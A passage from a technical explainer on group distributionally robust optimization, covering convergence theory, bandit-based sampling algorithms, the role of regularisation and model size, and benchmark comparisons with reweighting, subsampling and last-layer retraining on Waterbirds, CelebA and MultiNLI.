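- $B_\ell$ is the largest possible loss on an example.
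- $\log m$ reflects the distance from equal weights to all the weight on one group.

The expectation is over the random choice of groups and examples. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. If the number of groups doubles, keeping the bound the same also takes four times as many steps, ignoring the logarithm. With four groups and all three $B$ constants equal to 1, the bound is about $39/\sqrt{T}$, so the expected gap is at most 0.1 after roughly 153,000 steps, though actual training may reach that gap much sooner.

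The proof treats the model and the adversary as two players who each learn over time. A player's *regret* is how much worse it did over the whole run than with the best single choice in hindsight, given the other player's moves. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, set out the resulting decomposition:

$$\varepsilon_T \;\le\; \frac{\text{Regret}_\theta + \text{Regret}_q}{T}$$

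Good learning rules keep both regrets to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, so the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

This argument fails for neural networks in two places. First, gradient descent on a non-convex loss can stop at a poor solution, so the model's regret may stay high. Second, averaging the weights of two networks that work well can produce one that doesn't, so the averaged model may be worse than the models that went into it. For their benchmark comparisons, Sagawa and colleagues kept the model from the pass with the best worst-group validation accuracy instead of averaging. They report that the algorithm behaves well on their networks, but this is not a guarantee. Even in the convex case, the bound applies to the distribution that the algorithm samples from, so if this is a fixed training set, the bound does not cover the loss on new examples.

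Theory for non-convex models is still at an early stage. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives the first efficient algorithm with guarantees for learning a single neuron with squared loss, in a version of the problem that penalises group weights far from uniform. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) covers a broader class of problems, with group DRO as one application. It assumes that the objective satisfies an extended Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which is a condition on its shape.

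### Sampling groups by their weights

The factor $m$ in front of the bound comes from how the algorithm samples. Suppose all the weight is on one of four groups. Uniform sampling then picks a group with zero weight three times out of four, and the model's parameters don't change. To make the average step correct, the step must be four times as large when the weighted group is picked, which makes training noisy.

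Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, instead draw the group with probability $q_g$ and take a model step without multiplying by the weight. High-weight groups still have more influence, but because they come up more often. This turns the adversary's task into a *bandit* problem, in which a player learns the outcome only of the option it chose. To correct for groups that it rarely samples, the adversary divides the observed loss by the probability of the draw:

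$$q_g \;\leftarrow\; q_g \exp\!\left(\eta_q\, \frac{\ell(\theta; x, y)}{q_g}\right), \quad \text{then renormalise}$$

This is GDRO-EXP3, named after the bandit algorithm EXP3. The division makes the estimate correct on average, but it can be very noisy. If the algorithm draws a group with weight 0.001, a loss of 0.5 with a step size of 0.01 raises that weight to about 0.13 in one update. Soma and colleagues therefore moved to GDRO-EXP3P, which adds a small bonus to the groups' estimated losses and mixes the weights with a small uniform share, so that every group keeps a minimum chance of selection. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later adapted it to language models.

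For convex losses with gradients up to $G$, values up to $M$ and a parameter set of diameter $D$, the expected gap of GDRO-EXP3P is at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{G^2D^2 + 2M^2\, m\log m}{T}}$$

The number of groups, $m$, is now inside the square root, so the number of examples needed grows as $m \log m$ instead of $m^2 \log m$. Soma and colleagues also proved that, in general, any algorithm needs at least order $m$ examples.

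The first version of *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) claimed that a variant called GDRO-TINF matched the lower bound exactly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that the analysis mishandled dependencies between rounds, as they explain in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*. The worst group at the end of training depends on the random draws made during training, while standard regret bounds compare the adversary with a choice fixed in advance. The revised version of Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka's paper proves the result for GDRO-EXP3P, with the extra logarithmic factor, and keeps the faster rate of GDRO-TINF only for a weaker measure of error.

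Soma and colleagues tested the algorithms on linear models that predict income from US census data, with six groups defined by race and gender. Both new algorithms converged faster than the original. On synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, their advantage grew with the number of groups, as the theory predicts.

The results for neural networks are much less clear. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

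| Dataset and training | Sagawa and colleagues | GDRO-EXP3P | GDRO-TINF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 75.5% | 70.6% | 77.4% |
| Waterbirds, penalty on large weights | 84.9% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds, penalty and early stopping | 86.2% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 66.4% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| MultiNLI, penalty and early stopping | 77.7% | 76.9% | 78.1% |

Soma and colleagues conclude that their algorithms did best on almost all the datasets. But GDRO-EXP3P scored below the original algorithm in all three Waterbirds settings, and GDRO-TINF's leads with early stopping are smaller than the variation between runs. The new algorithms used a step size of 0.01 tuned for the original, so the comparison may understate how well they can perform. With only four or six groups, a better dependence on $m$ also can help only a little.

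### Later algorithms

Zhang and colleagues reached the $m \log m$ rate with two methods. One draws an example from every group in each round, and the other draws a single example per round and uses a different bandit algorithm. The first needs fewer rounds but more examples per round. FLEX-GDRO, by Bai and colleagues, accepts any number of examples $r$ from 1 to $m$ in each round, even if $r$ changes between rounds. It draws one group according to the weights and the other $r - 1$ uniformly from the remaining groups. For a constant $r$, the gap after $t$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{m \log m/(rt)}$. The flexibility in $r$ is useful when outside limits, such as expert annotators' time, determine how many examples are available. FLEX-GDRO also does not require the length of training to be set in advance.

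The lower limit of order $m$ applies to the hardest problems, and easier ones can need fewer examples. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the adversary's regret can depend on the number of groups that are candidates for the worst group in each round, instead of the total number of groups. If only 5 of 100 groups are ever candidates, the leading term in the number of examples falls by a factor of about 20.

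All these rates assume that the algorithm can draw fresh examples from any group, which is unrealistic for rare ones. For groups with limited examples, Zhang and colleagues drew larger batches from larger groups and scaled the group losses. This gave an error of order $(1/n_{\min} + 1/\sqrt{n_g}) \log m$ on group $g$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the error from learning on group $g$ alone as long as $n_g \le n_{\min}^2$. Waterbirds has $n_{\min} = 56$ and $56^2 = 3{,}136$, so only the group of landbirds on land, with 3,498 examples, exceeds the limit. However, the result applies to convex losses, not to the networks usually trained on this dataset.

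Other methods reuse a fixed training set. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) uses variance reduction, which makes gradient estimates less noisy. Carmon and Hausler, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, repeatedly solve the problem within a small ball around the current point. Both methods are for convex losses.

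### Learning from several distributions at once

A related field, *multi-distribution learning*, studies how many labelled examples a learner needs to do well on each of $k$ distributions. Its results cover any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension $d$, a measure of how complex the class is, and do not require a convex loss. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) summarises the known rates. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable worst-case error, a learner needs about $(d + k)/\epsilon^2$ examples in general and $(d + k)/\epsilon$ if some classifier makes no errors at all. In both cases, an extra distribution requires relatively few extra examples, because $k$ is added to $d$ instead of multiplying it.

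Hanashiro and colleagues showed that this changes when labels are noisy. They assumed that one classifier is the best on every distribution, but that a constant share of labels, such as a quarter, is wrong. With one distribution, about $d/\epsilon$ examples are still enough. With $k$ distributions, any learner needs at least about

$$\frac{d}{\epsilon} + k \cdot \min\left\{\frac{1}{\epsilon^2},\; \frac{d}{\epsilon}\right\}$$

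even if it may use a different classifier for each. The added cost comes from checking. A learner has to find out on which distributions its classifier is already good enough, and telling an error rate of 25% from one of $25\% + \epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples per distribution. For $d = 1{,}000$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, the formula gives about 1.1 million examples, ignoring constants, against 110,000 without label noise. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, found that a cost proportional to $k/\epsilon^2$ can remain even when the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, if no classifier in the class fits all the distributions perfectly and the learner must pick from that class.

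## Why the method needs strong regularisation

Group DRO learns from the losses on its training examples, and a large neural network can drive those losses close to zero in every group. The method then has almost nothing left to correct. The average training loss is a weighted sum of group losses, none of which can be negative, so a low average forces every group loss to be low:

$$\hat{L}_g(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{n}{n_g}\,\hat{L}_{\text{avg}}(\theta)$$

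The hats mark losses on the training examples. In Waterbirds, $n/n_g$ is about 86 for the smallest group, which has 56 of the 4,795 images. If ERM brings the average loss down to 0.0001, the loss on that group is at most 0.0086, so ERM has nearly minimised the worst-group training loss as well. The group weights also almost stop changing, because each update multiplies them by the exponential of a number close to zero.

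The failure appears only on new examples. The expected loss on a group is its training loss plus a *generalisation gap* $\delta_g$:

$$L_g(\theta) = \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \delta_g(\theta)$$

A network can fit the 56 waterbirds on land by learning what a waterbird looks like, or by relying on the background and memorising details of those 56 images. Both give a training loss near zero, but the second leaves a large gap between training and test loss. *Regularisation*, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, narrows this gap and keeps the training losses high enough for the worst-group objective to have an effect.

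### ERM and group DRO under three kinds of training

Sagawa and colleagues established this in 2019 with two pretrained networks, which they trained further on each task. They used ResNet50, an image network, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, for MultiNLI. They compared ERM and group DRO in three settings:

- **Standard training** continued until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly, which took 300 passes through Waterbirds, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI. For ResNet50, it included the usual small $L_2$ penalty, a term $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ that discourages large weights, with $\lambda = 0.0001$.
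- **A strong $L_2$ penalty** used $\lambda = 1$ for Waterbirds and $\lambda = 0.1$ for CelebA, which is 10,000 and 1,000 times the usual value.
- **Early stopping** ended training after one pass through the image datasets and three through MultiNLI.

The table gives accuracy on the test sets.

| Training | Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
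| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

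Under standard training, every model classified at least 99% of its worst group correctly on the training set. On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was no better than ERM's, or barely better.

Waterbirds is an exception. Group DRO reached 76.9% there and ERM reached 60.0%, although both fitted every training image. A later run of the same algorithm by Soma and colleagues gave a similar 75.5%, so the gain is probably not due to chance in a single run. A likely reason for it is that many networks fit the training set perfectly, and the group weights influence which of them training reaches before the losses vanish.

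With strong regularisation, no model could fit all the training data, and models trained with the two objectives made errors on different examples. On CelebA with the strong penalty, worst-group training accuracy was only 40.4% for ERM, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the generalisation gap, so most of this difference carried over to the test set, where worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO.

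Any loss in average accuracy was modest. With early stopping, group DRO scored between 0.6 and 2.8 points below ERM. When both methods used the strong penalty, group DRO scored 2.3 points below ERM on CelebA and 0.9 above it on Waterbirds. On CelebA, switching from standard ERM to group DRO with the strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 45.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.3.

Comparing ERM with group DRO within a row is cleaner than comparing across settings, because Sagawa and colleagues had to change the learning rate along with the penalty to keep training stable. On Waterbirds, the strong-penalty models used a learning rate 100 times lower than the standard models.

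A larger penalty does not always help. For BERT, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, and none gave better worst-group accuracy than no penalty, though early stopping helped a great deal. Results from 2026 are also mixed. *STaR-DRO* applied its variant of group DRO to the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and raising *weight decay* from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss in all nine groups examined. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each step and works much like an $L_2$ penalty. *Rank2Replace* (2026), which used group DRO as a baseline, found that the effect depended on the learning rate. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 improved worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but lowered it from 58.3% to 49.3% at 0.001. The best scores with and without weight decay were nearly equal, so weight decay and learning rate need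 tuning together.

### What a penalty does to ERM

The strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy, most clearly on Waterbirds, where it fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why this can happen. The paper studies linear regression with a squared loss and an $L_2$ penalty, where the label depends only on a true feature but a spurious feature is correlated with that true feature. With more examples than parameters and no penalty, the regression puts no weight on the spurious feature on average, because the true feature already explains everything in the label except noise.

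A penalty changes this. Take the simplest case, in which each feature is a single number with variance 1, the correlation between them is $\alpha$, and the correct weights are 1 on the true feature and 0 on the cue. The formula in the paper then implies a weight on the cue of

$$w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{\alpha\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \alpha^2}$$

where $\tau$ grows with the strength of the penalty. For $\alpha = 0.9$, the weights are:

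| $\tau$ | Weight on true feature | Weight on cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The penalty is the sum of the squared weights, so it is smaller when the weight is split between two features. Two weights of 0.5 give a penalty of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, while a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, and the predictions are nearly the same when the features are strongly correlated. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights towards zero.

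Bombari and Mondelli also proved that, with enough data, the penalty that minimises test loss on the original distribution lies in the range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the cue. Tuning for average performance therefore favours some reliance on the cue. They showed that a very wide network with fixed random features behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty, even when the developer adds no penalty. Their theory covers ERM, not group DRO, but it fits the table above, where regularisation helped the worst group only when combined with the worst-group objective.

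### Group adjustments

Even with a strong penalty, the generalisation gap differs between groups. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave the smallest group worse off at test time. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

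$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\left\{\hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

The constant $C$ sets the size of the adjustment. The square root follows the usual form of theoretical bounds, in which the gap shrinks as a group grows. The added term does not depend on $\theta$, so it can affect training only by changing which group counts as the worst. In ERM it would only add a constant to the average loss, so it would have no effect on training.

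With $C = 2$, the adjustments in Waterbirds are about 0.27 for waterbirds on land, 0.15 for landbirds on water, 0.06 for waterbirds on water and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjusted losses of the smallest and largest groups are equal when the training loss for waterbirds on land is about 0.23 lower than for landbirds on land.

On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy barely fell.

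Too large a $C$ overcompensates. At $C = 4$, the required difference between the smallest and largest groups in Waterbirds doubles to about 0.47. Sagawa and colleagues found that the small groups then did better at the expense of the large ones, so landbirds on land lost accuracy. Of the values they tried from 0 to 5, $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set. Choosing $C$ this way requires validation data with group labels. The formula is also only a rule of thumb, since it gives groups of the same size the same adjustment even if one is much more varied.

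### Why larger models can do worse

If fitting the training data too closely causes the problem, a larger model might make it worse even if the penalty stays the same. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A model is *overparameterised* when it is larger than it needs to be to fit the training set perfectly. They used a simpler objective than group DRO, one that gives each group the same fixed total weight.

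On CelebA, they trained a small ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features computed from the output of a fixed image network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while models that fitted the training set perfectly had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average test error improved with size on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models.

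Their explanation is that overparameterised models tend towards the solution that requires the least memorising. They illustrated it with 3,000 artificial examples, each containing 100 noisy readings of the label and 100 much cleaner readings of the cue. The cue agrees with the label in 90% of the examples, so a rule based on the cue misclassifies about 300. Averaging the noisy readings of the label gives a rule that misclassifies about 16%, or roughly 480. A large model can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the examples the rule gets wrong, and the cue leaves fewer to memorise.

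If this account is right, increasing model size should no longer raise worst-group error when the cue is less useful, and the simulations support this. When the cue agreed with the label on 90% of examples, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 55%. With groups of equal size, a rule based on the cue would be wrong on 1,500 examples, and the large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Replacing the cue with pure noise also stopped larger size from raising worst-group error.

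Sagawa and colleagues made the argument exact for a linear model with a true feature, a cue and $N$ noise features. When $N$ is large, the noise in each example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so a weight in the direction of one example's noise changes the prediction for that example alone. Such weights are how the model memorises. If $\sigma^2$ is the size of the noise and $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are constants, then the smallest weights that fit the training data satisfy

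$$\lVert w_{\text{cue}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{true}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $w_{\text{cue}}$ uses the cue but not the true feature, and $w_{\text{true}}$ does the opposite. As in the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described, fitting the training data with the cue takes a smaller weight norm when minority examples are rare, because that norm grows only with their number, $n_{\text{min}}$.

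With enough noise features, reweighting does not help in this model, because training approaches the same max-margin classifier whatever fixed positive weights the groups have. Sagawa and colleagues proved that this classifier's worst-group error is at least two thirds, while a reweighted model without noise features can have one below one quarter. The proof assumes that the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is in ordinary datasets.

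They then tested the explanation by cutting every group to the size of the smallest instead of reweighting the examples. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A model that used the true feature now had far less to memorise, and larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting.

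Later work supports the role of memorisation. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki et al., 2024) trained a model by ERM on data in which the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time and was easier to learn than the true feature. When examples had no individual features, the model learned the cue first, then had to learn the true feature to fit the remaining 10%, and ended up doing well on every group. When each example also carried its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions. This brought the training loss to zero, so the model had no need to learn the true feature.

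*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorised examples inside a ResNet50 trained by ERM on Waterbirds. Switching off the one to three channels with the largest gradients or weights changed training accuracy on a minority group by up to 12 percentage points (22 of the 184 landbirds on water), but on the majority groups by no more than about 2 points. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these channels helped the network to recall particular training images. However, the network classified only 48% of the landbirds on water correctly in training, so it had memorised some of the exceptions but was far from zero training loss.

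### Pretrained and larger models

Increasing model size does not always harm worst-group performance. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT under plain ERM. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of their settings. With pretrained networks, they did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, though not on CelebA. This is compatible with the results from 2020, in which size hurt models trained with reweighting. Small reweighted models had an advantage on the worst group that they could lose, whereas ERM did badly on that group at every size.

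Pretraining may help because a network that already has useful features can learn more from a few exceptions. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) traced the benefit to better generalisation from the minority of examples that contradict the cue. The models still failed on patterns missing from the training data. The benefit varies by dataset. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds for a large pretrained ConvNeXt, a newer image network. On CelebA, no base model in the study scored above 51%.

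Worst-group accuracy also depends on the balance of the training data. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, without early stopping. When they balanced the classes with a method suited to the dataset, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the gains continued well beyond the size at which models fitted the training set perfectly. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments, worst-group accuracy fell slightly beyond that size. Perfect training accuracy is therefore a warning sign of poor worst-group accuracy, but does not guarantee it.

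More recent evidence on scale comes from models that were not trained on the benchmark. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images to text descriptions, with up to 3.6 billion parameters. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark. Its rank correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA, which has one spurious attribute, and 0.05 on UrbanCars, which has two.

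Larger models often differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network changed. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, so the effect of size was unpredictable rather than consistently harmful. The amount of pretraining data predicted worst-group accuracy more reliably, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Careful selection of that data may also matter. Models pretrained on one filtered dataset of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size, although these averages do not control for network type.

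Language models show a similar pattern at much larger sizes. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and share their supervised fine-tuning data. That data contained accidental regularities. For example, it had short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, and the models learned to give short answers in those languages. The smallest model learned such regularities most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree, with no clear trend across sizes.

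## Comparison with reweighting and retraining

Group DRO adjusts its group weights throughout training. A developer could instead fix the weights in advance and do without the adversary. *Importance weighting* takes this approach. It minimises

$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} w_g \hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

for constant weights $w_g$ that add up to 1. The most common choice, *upweighting*, sets every $w_g$ to $1/m$, so all groups count equally whatever their size. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then has about 62 times the influence of each landbird on land.

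### When fixed weights can replace the adversary

Sagawa and colleagues proved that some set of fixed group weights reproduces the group DRO solution if the loss is convex and continuous and the set of models is convex, closed and bounded. The weighted gradients of the worst groups cancel at that solution, and because the loss is convex, the point where they cancel is also a minimum of the weighted loss.

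Upweighting can miss the best worst-group loss even in a convex problem, because it does not account for how hard each group is. For example, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and two groups have losses $L_1 = \theta^2$ and $L_2 = 4(1-\theta)^2$. The worst-group loss is lowest at $\theta = 2/3$, where both losses equal 0.44. Fixed weights of 2/3 and 1/3 lead to the same $\theta$, but equal weights lead to $\theta = 0.8$, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. The right weights depend on the solution, so finding them means solving the worst-group problem anyway.

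For non-convex losses, there may be no right weights at all. Sagawa and colleagues gave a counterexample with two equally common data points, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The group DRO solution $\theta^*$ has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. The following losses fit that description:

| Model | Loss on $z_1$ | Loss on $z_2$ | Worst case |
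|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The model $\theta^*$ has a weighted loss of 0.6 whatever the weights, while $\theta_1$ has a weighted loss of $w_2$ and $\theta_2$ has a weighted loss of $w_1$. Since the weights add up to 1, at least one of them is at most 0.5, so at least one of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ always has a lower weighted loss than $\theta^*$.

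The counterexample compares objectives rather than training runs. Fixed weights may fail for neural networks, but group DRO's algorithm isn't guaranteed to find $\theta^*$ for them either. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the adversary helps in practice.

### ERM, upweighting and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues compared the three methods on their benchmarks. For upweighting, they sampled every group with equal probability. They searched the same range of $L_2$ penalties for each method and kept the model from the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Group DRO could also use group adjustments, but only at one penalty strength, which limited its advantage from having an extra setting to tune.

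| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, upweighting | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, upweighting alone achieved almost nine tenths of group DRO's improvement over ERM. Group DRO's remaining leads of 3.4 and 5.6 points are uncertain because the worst groups in the test sets are small. They are about 2 and 1.5 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent.

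On MultiNLI, by contrast, upweighting did worse than ERM on both measures, and group DRO's lead of 12.9 points is about six standard errors. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasised the rare group and so hurt performance on the others. Group DRO avoids this because a group's weight stops growing relative to the others once its loss is no longer higher than theirs.

### Balancing the groups by discarding data

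Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with simple baselines, using more extensive tuning. Their *group reweighting* is the equal-probability sampling described above. *Group subsampling*, also used in the experiments on model size, randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest before ERM training. This leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 9,126 of the 206,175 sentence pairs in MultiNLI. A third baseline, *class reweighting*, balances only the classes, so it needs no group labels in training.

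For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and ran each combination five times. They chose the best combination by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
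| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The differences among the three methods that use group labels in training were statistically significant only on MultiNLI. Group DRO's higher mean comes almost entirely from that dataset.

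ERM also did far better than in the earlier comparison, where it scored 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. The wider search probably explains most of the change. Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds shrank from 27.7 points to 1.6. Such tuning still depends on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO, so model selection mattered more than which of the two training objectives was used.

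For MultiNLI, Idrissi and colleagues offer a conjecture. Negation words are rare, so a model has to learn many other features to do well, and for that it needs a lot of data. Subsampling throws most of the data away. Reweighting has a milder form of the same problem when training stops early, because it draws examples with replacement. After $k$ draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples seen is

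$$N\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^{k}\right)$$

Training of the best reweighted model on MultiNLI stopped after two passes. If each pass makes as many draws as there are training pairs, those two passes used about 64% of the largest group and used each entailment pair with a negation word about 45 times. Group DRO can correct a mild correlation like this one with a smaller change in the weights than reweighting makes.

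On the other datasets, subsampling had the practical advantage of depending much less on regularisation. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, its mean score fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for group reweighting. A possible explanation comes from the theory of linear classifiers, where fixed weights do not change the max-margin classifier that unregularised training approaches, but removing examples can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for support vector machines on heavy-tailed data, cutting all groups to the same size can lower the worst-group error. In such data, a large group tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one, and extreme examples can determine where a max-margin boundary lies.

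Subsampling is also faster per pass, with a median of 5 minutes against 39 for group DRO. The difference in total training time can be smaller. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled model needed about 175 passes through its 224 images, while the best group DRO model needed 6 passes through the full set, so the subsampled model processed more images in total.

### Retraining only the last layer

Subsampling trains the whole network on a small balanced set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a balanced set is often needed only for the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

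1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, which computes the class scores as weighted sums of the network's internal features.
3. Compute these features for a small set of examples with equally large groups, preferably examples that the network has not trained on.
4. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with an $L_1$ penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

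Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights.

DFR can work only if ERM has already learned the true feature. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Waterbirds models on the same birds against a plain grey background. A model trained on data with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A model trained without any images in which bird and background conflicted scored 38.4% and 94.0%. Training directly on grey images raised accuracy on them only slightly, to 95.5%. The models had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but the background could still outweigh the bird in their predictions.

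The class score for a full image was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A new last layer can therefore reduce the background's contribution and keep the bird's. However, the true feature was hard to recover when the cue was a simple handwritten digit, the true feature was a photograph of a car or truck, and the two agreed in every training image.

The table compares worst-group accuracy for ERM, group DRO and three versions of DFR. The first version retrains the last layer on validation data and the second on a balanced subset of the training data. The third also uses training data for the last layer, but leaves the rare groups out of the initial ERM training.

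| Dataset | ERM | DFR, validation data | DFR, training data | DFR, rare groups left out at first | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 69.9% |

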